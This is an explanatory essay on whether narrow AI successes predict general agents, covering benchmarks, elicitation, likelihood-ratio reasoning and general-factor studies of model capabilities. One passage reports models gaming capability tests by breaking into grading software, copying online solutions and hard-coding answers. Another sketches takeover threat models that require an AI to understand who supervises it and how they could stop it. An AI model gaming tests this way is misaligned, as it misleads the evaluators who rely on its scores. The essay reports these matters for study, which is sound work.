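# From narrow AI abilities to a general agent: what can be extrapolated and what can be combined

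## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to do things that take intelligence in people. Most of its successes have come one task at a time. Programs beat the best human players at chess and then at Go, and later systems held conversations, wrote software, proved theorems and found security holes. A general agent would be a single system that could complete most kinds of intellectual work, including unfamiliar work, without a person directing each step. People who know these successes equally well disagree about how much one can infer from them about the prospect of such an agent.

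Daniel Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI. In a statement reprinted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), he says that he now expects an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, in 2027. The magazine reports that models already surpass people at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, and that some are formidably skilled at breaking into computers. Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, two long-standing critics of AI companies, discuss much of the same evidence in *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* ("Opinion: Is 'superintelligence' approaching? Don't be fooled by AI companies' hype", 2026). They argue that the year's hacking incidents resulted from poor security and that the mathematical results proved less novel once experts examined them.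 They add that talk of a "runaway model" shifts responsibility from the companies to their products. A stronger version of their view would be that the models have only learned isolated tricks, which pose no large-scale threat.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Richard Hanania attributes part of the disagreement about AI to where people look for evidence. People who consider AI a normal technology, as he does, watch market indicators, while those who expect unlimited prosperity or the end of the world listen to people in the industry. A critic writing as Mouthy Infidel points instead to several measures of AI capability that have grown exponentially, and says that extrapolating them suggests very little time is left. More data would help but would not settle the disagreement alone, because each side conflates three different inferences.

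### Three inferences

A model that writes excellent software may not be good at deciding which software is worth writing. Inferring the second skill from the first requires a reason to think the two go together. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents new tests from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. In one test METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model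 for success, works well where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to show. Sceptics also need a reason to generalise from one skill to another, since a model's failure to design a good evaluation does not show that it lacks real skill at writing software.

Forecasts require a different inference, from present performance to future performance. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. This measure has grown exponentially, but extending the trend assumes that whatever drove the growth will persist, and Mother Jones notes that recent gains came alongside huge infusions of money and computing power that may not continue. It also assumes that the measure tracks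 what we care about. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that AI capability has no scale like Celsius, on which each added degree means the same amount of extra heat. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated benchmark results with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the extrapolations overstate the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time by a factor of more than 30.

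What AI cannot do now is no safer as a guide to the future. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimate of how often AI agents finish, without help, research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The estimate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

The remaining step is from a collection of abilities to an agent. A person can know how to read a map, drive a car and speak Portuguese and still fail to get to Lisbon, because the journey requires doing these things in the right order and coping when a road is closed. In a post with the same title as its 2025 paper, METR similarly observed that the AI agents of that time often seemed to struggle with stringing together long sequences of actions more than they lacked the skills for single steps. So a system that passes a test of each skill might still fail the whole task. Conversely, it would be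 a mistake to see that a model by itself only produces text and conclude that nothing built around it could act.

A person can accept one of these inferences and reject the others. Someone might expect models to become good at nearly everything but remain tools that answer when asked. Someone else might think today's models are already capable agents within software engineering but doubt that this skill will spread to other fields.

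### Capability, benchmarks and models

Capability means what a system can do under the best conditions anyone has found so far, rather than what it did in one test. A chess engine that loses a game on a slow phone still has the capability it shows on a fast computer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing systems. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a score of 74.2% on it for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 using tools, a figure reported by Anthropic itself. A score can understate capability if the testers gave poor instructions or withheld a tool the model needed, and can overstate it if the questions and answers were in the model's training text.

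Most of the systems in dispute contain a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). It produces an answer by predicting one word, adding it to the text, and repeating until the answer is complete. Predicting well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, which is why training on this single task can yield so many skills. Developers then train the model further to make it useful. Most people encounter language models as chatbots.

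A model by itself only outputs text. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Suppose a company leaves a coding agent to work for a day. The harness gives the model the assignment and a list of files, and the model writes a command. The harness runs the command on a real computer and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes another command. After hundreds of rounds, the agent may have produced a working program or a broken one. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another, so a claim about what "the model" can do is often a claim about the model and harness together.

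Narrow ability is skill at one kind of task that doesn't imply skill at others. The chess engine has narrow ability, since it can play chess but could not draft a letter. General ability is competence across most kinds of intellectual task, including unfamiliar ones. A chatbot that can explain a lease, correct a spreadsheet and summarise a paper on photosynthesis is much closer to general ability, even if it makes mistakes.

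In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser warns against using "general" to mean "very good". He treats level of intelligence as a separate dimension from generality. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, even dates artificial general intelligence (AGI) from those early models. Other researchers think that today's far stronger models still do not qualify, and much of that dispute depends on what the speakers mean by the term.

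"Human-level" causes similar trouble because humans differ so much from one another. The term has a definite meaning only when the speaker specifies a comparison group and a range of tasks. A chess program that wins half its games against club players is human-level at chess compared with those players, but not compared with grandmasters, and it is not human-level at cooking by any comparison. Ben Goertzel, who took up the idea of AGI when it was unfashionable, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", and there is no reason for a machine's progress to pause there.

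An agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions towards a goal and adjusts them to what happens. The coding agent at work for a day fits, since it tries something, sees a test fail and tries something else. The definition is not universal. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the field and found no standard one. OpenAI's wording is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which stresses the result, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and its use of tools. Lassiter and Bent therefore treat agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions:

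- environmental interaction, or how well the system understands its surroundings and affects them;
- learning and adaptation, or whether it improves and changes its behaviour;
- autonomy, or how far it operates without outside guidance;
- goal-directed behaviour, or whether it can form, understand and achieve objectives;
- temporal coherence, or whether its memory, context and intent stay consistent over time.

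A system can be high on one of these and low on another. For example, the coding agent may work all day without supervision but start the next morning with no memory of what it did. The plain definition also does not require a system to keep one stable set of goals across tasks, which is a stronger property that needs separate evidence.

### Generality without agency, and agency without generality

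A language model with no harness has great breadth but almost no agency. It can give a good answer to a question about kidney disease, contract law, or the causes of the Thirty Years' War. But it does not look anything up or check whether its advice worked, and it takes no further step unless somebody asks.

The chess engine is the reverse case. It has one goal, to win the game. It compares possible lines of play many moves ahead, chooses a move, and discards its plan when the opponent's reply spoils it. It is an agent on the board, but it cannot represent or affect anything else.

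Evidence of breadth is therefore not automatically evidence of agency, or vice versa. A harness can give the question-answerer agency without changing what it knows. The separation is less clean in practice, though. If a person supplies the missing part by carrying out every answer the model gives and reporting what happened, the two together behave much like an agent.

Arguments about catastrophe depend heavily on this distinction. According to Mother Jones, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has warned that if AI systems speed up AI research in a feedback loop, the resulting systems could quickly develop novel weapons and overpower human civilisation. A chess engine could not do that, however strong, and neither could an encyclopaedia. Many arguments of this kind require a system that can plan over many steps, because seizing control is a long task. They also require the system to understand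 its own situation, including who supervises it and how they could stop it, and to act across several domains, since a system that could only write malicious software would still need money, equipment and people's cooperation. Other arguments do not require such a system. A criminal can do great damage with a narrow tool for finding security holes, without any agent, so showing that AI systems are only narrow would address some fears about AI but not others.

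### Systems in late November 2026

Between 9 and 18 November 2026, the three big American laboratories all released new flagship models. TecAdmin lists Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, three further members of Google's Gemini 4 family, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counts twelve major models from those three companies and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November. Mother Jones reports that a mathematician at Anthropic claims to have used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, but the magazine gives no independent confirmation.

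The measurements from that month are mixed. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), they concluded that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI, which mainly assisted human researchers who remained in control. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress on a similar metric.

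OpenAI reports that its agents' success rate without help varies widely by type of task. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top two places on Epoch's own index of general capability, but none of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

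## What success at narrow tasks does and does not show

People have believed since the start of AI research that each new success brings general intelligence closer. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, announced that there were already machines that could think, learn and create. He predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that machines would in time handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared such predictions with the results. The chess program that Simon had helped to write lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

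### From narrow success to general ability

The reasoning that Dreyfus attacked can be set out in steps:

1. A program has done something that takes intelligence in people.
2. All such tasks lie on one continuum of intelligence, so progress on any of them is progress towards general ability.
3. Nothing further along the continuum will stop that progress.
4. Therefore general ability is closer than before, and continued work will reach it.

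In 1963, the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman placed existing programs at the low end of a continuum and wrote that nobody had demonstrated "an insurmountable hurdle" between them and human intelligence. Dreyfus replied that a fifteenth-century alchemist could have said the same about finding a stone that turns any element into any other. The alchemist would have been right that nobody had proved it impossible, but he would still have had no reason to expect success.

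Dreyfus later called this inference the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists it first among four fallacies that she thinks make AI researchers overconfident. Her examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each hailed as a step towards much more general AI. She also quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who compared the inference to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing does take the monkey higher, but the method stops working at the top of the tree.

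Premise 2 is the weakest. People who play excellent chess can nearly always hold a conversation, so among people the first skill is a fair sign of the second. But a program can find the same moves by searching an enormous number of positions, which is no help in conversation. Machine translation went wrong in a slightly different way. Dreyfus quotes Bar-Hillel's account of the first year of research, when workers solved so many problems so quickly that they felt a working system was nearly ready. They had solved the easy problems, and the few that remained were very hard, so counting the solved problems made the work look closer to finished than it was.

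Mitchell believes that the missing ingredient is common sense, by which she means the basic knowledge of space, time, causes and other agents that infants have, and the ability to apply it in new situations. She argues that if a machine had learned something in the human sense, we would expect it to use that knowledge in different contexts, but machines often could not.

So the conclusion does not follow from the premises, but it could still be true. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted only twelve seconds, yet it was a first step towards flying across the Atlantic. To tell whether an early success is a step towards a larger goal, we need to know something about the method and how far it can go.

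### Ngo's two replies

Richard Ngo (2021), an AI safety researcher, agreed in an April comment on *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited practice data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he considered few-shot learning important, so he thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence.

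In few-shot learning, a user puts a few examples of a task into the text that the model reads, and the model continues the pattern without further training. For example, a user might write three customer complaints, each followed by the name of the department that should handle it, and then add a fourth complaint. GPT-3 could often name the right department, while a chess engine could not use the examples at all. GPT-3 therefore had a limited form of the ability that Mitchell said machines lacked, which was to apply what they had learned somewhere new.

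Later systems have mostly supported Ngo on this point. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested frontier models on cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare. Such a range of tests would have been pointless for Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Still, the success of GPT-3's successors is not all due to few-shot learning, since developers have also trained them heavily on particular skills, especially coding and mathematics. Their range of abilities also has gaps, as METR found when it asked models to design evaluations.

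Ngo's other reply concerned Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make a computer match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that evolution has given our brains the results of a billion years of experience in sensing and moving, so we do these things without noticing how difficult they are, while deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent addition. Mitchell takes the paradox as a reason to be less impressed by machines' success at games, since even Go, one of the hardest games for people, need not be hard for machines.

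Ngo accepted the paradox and pointed out that it also gives a reason to expect more from machines. If chess and Go turned out to be easy for them, perhaps mathematics and physics will too. Chess and Go are finite games with fixed rules, whereas mathematics and physics are open-ended, and in 2021 this was a good objection. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken it, even if Gebru and Bender are right that these were less novel than they first seemed.

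The paradox has also been a poor guide to what will be hard for machines next. Mitchell included carrying on a conversation in her list of things that people do without much thought and that are hardest for machines, but chatbots now do it routinely. She put translation among the tasks that had proved relatively easy, though in 1965 Dreyfus had described it as the field's "most unequivocal failure".

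### From narrow abilities to the impossibility of general agents

The opposite argument is also easier to judge once we write out all its premises:

1. AI systems have so far demonstrated only narrow abilities.
2. If general agents were possible, some system would have demonstrated general ability by now.
3. Therefore general agents are ruled out.

People who make this argument usually leave out premise 2, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Failing to demonstrate an ability does not show that the ability is absent, let alone that no future system could have it. Similarly, a doctor who hasn't ordered an X-ray has no evidence of a fracture, but the leg may still be broken.

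Dreyfus made a version of this mistake in the same paper that criticised the first one. He concluded from the difficulties of his day "that the boundary is near", partly because no program could play even amateur chess. He also expected attempts to borrow human ways of judging a chess position to fail, because he thought those ways depended on forms of thought that a digital computer could not have. Computers later beat the best human players at chess and Go. Dreyfus had described the chess programs of 1965 accurately, but their failures were weak evidence about later programs.

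Dreyfus also argued that nobody could break down human thinking into discrete, definite steps, and that a machine able to cope with everyday situations therefore could not be a digital computer. In reply, Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), which distinguishes the empirical parts of Dreyfus's case from the a priori parts, those that are supposed to hold whatever the experiments show. Every new success weakens a case against general agents that rests on a record of failures, but does not affect one that rests on a proof.

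A more recent article by the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland, *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized*, uses both. It grants that narrow AI has made impressive progress, claims that general AI is not much closer, and argues that general AI is impossible in principle because computers are "not in the world". Only the last claim could rule out general AI, and it needs its own defence. Present-day language models are hard to fit into this tradition. They learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, which fits Dreyfus's complaint about the methods of the 1960s, but they still run on digital computers.

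Premise 1 is also less plausible than it used to be. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a "narrow and general dilemma", in which AI agents achieve excellent results on specific tasks but cannot match the breadth of problems that humans can solve. That may well be true of every system today, but a system can be less broad than a person without being narrow. A model that writes software, answers exam questions and finds security holes has more kinds of skill than the chess engine, which has one. Nobody has yet demonstrated a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work without direction.

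### The same observations as evidence

Neither argument is a proof, but the observations behind them can still be evidence. To calculate how much an observation should change the odds that a hypothesis is true, we multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

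Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that general agents are coming soon, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A model then does something striking, and she judges this 1.5 times as likely if general agents are coming soon as if they are not. All successes so far have been narrow, and she judges that 0.8 times as likely if general agents are coming soon as if they are not.

| Evidence (all figures invented) | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
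|---|---|---|---|
| The striking success alone | 1.5 | 0.375 | about 27% |
| "Only narrow successes so far" alone | 0.8 | 0.20 | about 17% |
| Both, treated as independent | 1.2 | 0.30 | about 23% |

None of these changes is dramatic. To go from 20% to 90%, she would need evidence 36 times more likely if general agents were coming soon than if they were not. To go down to 1%, she would need evidence about 25 times less likely if they were coming soon. To rule them out, she would need an observation that could not occur if they were coming soon. Someone who moves from a benchmark record to near-certainty, in either direction, is implicitly using a ratio of this size and should be able to defend it.

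The dispute is therefore about the ratios. If Mitchell is right, a new record at a single game should have a ratio close to 1, because AI has set many such records and general AI has not followed any of them. Few-shot learning should have a higher ratio, because we would expect systems on the way to a general agent to learn unfamiliar tasks from a few examples, but would not expect this of a better chess engine.

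It is also easy to count the same evidence many times. If ten successes were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, they would raise a probability of 20% to about 94%. But if the ten tests all draw on the same underlying skill, the first success makes the other nine unsurprising, so they add little evidence. Only data can show how far different abilities rise together.

For failures, the ratio depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if it was there. Bandana Kaur, a researcher at the security firm APIsec, works this out for safety tests, in which evaluators send a model many prompts and look for harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a riskier model with one that gives harmful answers half as often, and asks what it means if a test finds no harmful answers at all. With *n* independent prompts, and harm rates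 of *p* for the riskier model and *p*/2 for the safer one, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

If the riskier model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred, a clean result on 520 prompts has a ratio of about 0.07, which is strong evidence that the model is the safer one. If the rate is one in a thousand, the ratio is 0.77, and the same result is very weak evidence. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, and Kaur's rates are illustrative, not measured from a real model.

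Making a test more discriminating helps far more than making it longer. Kaur imagines a procedure that draws out the harmful behaviour 90% of the time if the model is of the dangerous kind and 10% of the time if it is not. If that procedure fails once, the likelihood ratio is about 0.11. If the procedure succeeds 90% of the time with both kinds, its failure is no evidence at all. One reproducible harmful answer is very strong evidence that the model can produce such answers, but a clean record on ordinary prompts is almost no evidence that a cleverer prompt would fail.

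The sceptic's 0.8 needs the same kind of support. The fact that AI has had only narrow successes so far is strong evidence against general agents arriving soon if the tests run to date would very probably have revealed their forerunners, but weak evidence if those tests were too short or gave the models too few tools.

### When a score is too low or too high

A test score is only evidence about capability. According to Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, most AI evaluations tacitly use a model from human testing, φ = θ + ε, where φ is the observed score, θ is the true ability, and ε is random error that averages out to zero. On this model, a tired student who misreads a question loses a mark by bad luck, and a longer test gives a fairer result. AI systems also make errors that are not random, because their answers shift with the phrasing of a question, the system's settings and the surrounding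 text. Jo and Wilson add a term to the model for each of these. Adding more questions will not remove such an error if every question has the same awkward format.

Scores are often too low because of weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full capability through prompting, tools or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is only a claim about one test configuration. It cites 2024 work by METR, which found that elicitation mattered much more than model version on certain agentic tasks.

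AISI's standard cybersecurity tests stopped each attempt after 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million, its estimate of the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. In a separate simulated attack on a computer network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

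In AISI's data, agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer, so a low fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The results at 2.5 million tokens alone would have made the models seem unable to handle long tasks, when in many cases they had only run out of tokens. AISI therefore treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound.

More computing power does not always improve results. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, AISI found that every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and help little where feedback is weak or absent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that letting models submit answers repeatedly improves performance on many benchmarks, but in some of its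 experiments the model learned whether each answer was correct. A score obtained that way is informative about hacking, because a hacker finds out whether a break-in worked, but less informative about drafting contracts, where a lawyer may not discover a mistake for years.

Scores can be too high even when the test questions weren't in the training text. A flawed test may accept a program that doesn't do what the question asked, though it may also reject a correct one, which makes the score too low. A model can also learn a shortcut. Mitchell describes reading tests on which machines outscored people by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, though they remained far below human ability at reading in general.

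More capable systems have found more elaborate shortcuts. In a 2026 study of cheating, AISI notes that models taking capability tests have tried to break into the testing software to find out how it awards marks, searched the internet for existing solutions, and written programs that contain the expected answers instead of computing them. An automatic marker can record each of these as a success at the intended task. AISI says this can make evaluations overstate what a model can do, and it includes a manual review in all the capability evaluations it publishes. A score that is wrong about the intended skill may still be evidence of another one, since breaking into the testing software takes some hacking ability.

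## Whether AI abilities rise together

In almost every set of tests that researchers have analysed, language models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people in 1904. Psychologists call it the positive manifold, which means that every pair of tests has a positive correlation. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 if two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear trend, and −1 if one set falls in a straight line as the other rises.

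A positive manifold gives some basis for extrapolating between tasks. If models that are good at mathematics are usually also good at law, a new record in mathematics is evidence about law. The same correlation means that successive records are not independent successes.

### A worked example

Researchers use two related methods to measure how much a set of tests has in common. Suppose five models take three tests (all figures invented):

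| Model | Coding | Mathematics | History | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 60 | −1.8 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 65 | −1.5 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 80 | 0.7 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 75 | 1.5 |
| E | 60 | 40 | 70 | 1.1 |

Coding and mathematics correlate at 0.8, and history correlates with each of them at 0.6. All three correlations are positive, a pattern called a positive manifold.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for one number per model that preserves as much of the table as possible:

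1. Rescale each test so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1. Otherwise history would count for less, because its scores are close together. The three tests now have a total variance of 3.
2. Find the weighted sum of the three rescaled scores that varies most from model to model, using weights whose squares add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.60 for coding, 0.60 for mathematics and 0.54 for history. This sum is the first principal component, and the last column of the table gives its value for each model.
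3. Divide the variance of the general score, which is 2.34, by the total of 3. The first component accounts for 78% of the variance. It would account for 33% if the tests were uncorrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated.
4. Repeat the search for whatever the first component missed. The second component contrasts history with the other two tests and accounts for another 15%. Model C, the best historian, is at one end of it, and model E, the best coder, is at the other.

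Factor analysis assumes that each score depends partly on hidden factors that several tests share and partly on something specific to that test, including random error. A test's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.89 each for coding and mathematics and 0.67 for history fit the example, since 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8 and 0.89 × 0.67 is about 0.6. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor accounts for, which is 80% each for coding and mathematics and 45% for history (68% on average).

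That is less than the 78% from PCA, which doesn't separate the variance the tests share from the variance specific to each test. Some studies instead report a factor's share of the common variance, which leaves out the test-specific part. So a study that reports 75% has not necessarily found a stronger general factor than one that reports 65%.

Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. A common method, parallel analysis, keeps only factors larger than those found in random data of the same size.

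### From three factors to one

Ryan Burnell and colleagues applied factor analysis to 29 language models in 2023. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that they found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as they had expected with so few language models. Comprehension was moderately correlated with the other two factors, so the three were not separate abilities.

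Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed a much larger sample of 591 models on 12 tests and found that a single factor stood out. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. In people, the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50%, so the models' abilities looked more closely related than people's. Part of the difference may come from the tests. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, which a full human intelligence test would include. Half had more than 500 questions, too many for a person to finish without tiring, and long tests have less random error, which leads to higher correlations.

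Ilić and Gignac expected to find four groups of abilities under the general factor, as in a standard theory of human intelligence, but found only one, which combined reading with specialised knowledge. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models learned in training.

The result is similar for more recent models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the total variance. But the number of factors depends on the method. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) notes that another team found eight factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using a different rule for how many to keep.

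*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest figure, from the smallest sample. In a PCA of 19 models with scores on all of five well-known benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer nevertheless believes that the general factor is weakening. When he divided models by release date and used four of the benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for those from the next six months, and 64% for later models. His explanation is that developers at first all relied on building larger models, which improved every skill at once. Some of them then trained models to reason at length before answering, which helped more with hard mathematics and science than with recalling facts.

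The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The 64% comes from only four models. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share never fell below 90% and ended at 93.3%. He also points out that a benchmark stops separating the best models once they approach full marks, which could weaken the correlations even if the underlying abilities still rose together.

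Krakauer also argues that specialised abilities lie hidden under the general one. After he removed the first component, the remaining scores had an average correlation of −0.24. However, arithmetic alone would produce a figure like that. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must sum to nearly zero. Five sets of scores that sum to zero and have similar spreads will have an average correlation of about −0.25, whether or not any model has specialised. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlated with coding.

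### Models released years apart

Studies like these often compare models from different years, which can create a correlation between unrelated skills. Suppose one model from 2023 scores 20 at coding and 30 at history, and another scores 30 at coding and 20 at history. Of two models from 2026, one scores 70 at coding and 80 at history, and the other scores 80 at coding and 70 at history. Within each year, the model with the higher coding score has the lower history score. But across all four models the correlation is 0.92, because the newer models are better at both.

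Three of the studies tried to remove this effect. Krakauer fitted a straight-line trend over time to each of his five benchmarks and analysed how far each model was above or below that trend. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, but every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated.

Kearns removed the effect of model size instead, measuring size by the number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training. Among 4,395 models on 19 difficult language and reasoning tasks, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A single factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. It split into three substantial factors when he used a statistical model that included size and allowed for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of the scale. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. His own results make this doubtful,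 because the factor split in almost the same way when he allowed for the levelling-off but left size out. Controlling for size also left an average correlation of 0.48, so much of the correlation needs another explanation.

Zhu used a more recent sample, taken in July 2026 from a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It contains 96 configurations (models with a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date, that factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. But the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a rise of 5 percentage points to a drop of 33, so the sample is too small to establish a drop.

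Release date and size therefore explain some of the correlation, but probably not most of it. Removing the time trend makes sense for a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month. But a forecaster who wants to know whether next year's models will improve at law as well as at mathematics should keep it, because the trend includes real progress in many skills at once.

### Epoch's index and the dimensions it leaves out

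If one number captures most of the differences between models, it makes sense to publish it. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks. No model has taken them all, and the older benchmarks are too easy for new models, so an average would be misleading. Epoch AI instead uses models that took more than one benchmark to work out how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another. For example, if the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder. If other models took the second benchmark and a third, all three can be placed on one scale of difficulty. Models get a higher index value for doing well on harder benchmarks, and Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test.

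The method assumes that a single scale is enough. To check this, Epoch ran a PCA on the scores behind the index and reported the results in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component's weights were all positive and fairly similar, and it accounted for about half the variance. That is much less than Krakauer's 90%, but Epoch included many more kinds of benchmark and had to estimate many missing scores.

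Epoch's second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch thinks this reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on coding agents. If so, a developer can improve some skills without improving others as much.

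A single scale works even less well once it includes people. Most people get nearly full marks on abstract visual puzzles but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can fit both. An extended version of the index, completed in August 2026, therefore has four scales, which roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. It also treats groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as additional test-takers. The best models scored above every human group on the scientific scale but below the experts on abstract puzzles.

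The four scales predicted left-out scores much better than one scale did, but only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Repeated runs produced the same four scales only after the researchers built in the assumptions that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

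Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar mismatch on a smaller scale. They gave ten models and a small group of people versions of three psychological tests: completing patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and working out a rule that changes without warning. They compared which versions were hard for each model with which were hard for people. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had a pattern of difficulty like the human one. The other eight models' patterns were either unrelated to it or the reverse of it. So a factor that ranks models well against each other could still predict poorly which human jobs they can do.

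### Whether the tests measure different things

A strong general factor might also mean that the tests are less varied than their names suggest. This is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Kearns describes two conditions for it: mathematics tests should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of, say, geography (discriminant validity). If they do not, nobody can tell from the scores whether they measure mathematical ability or general skill at benchmarks.

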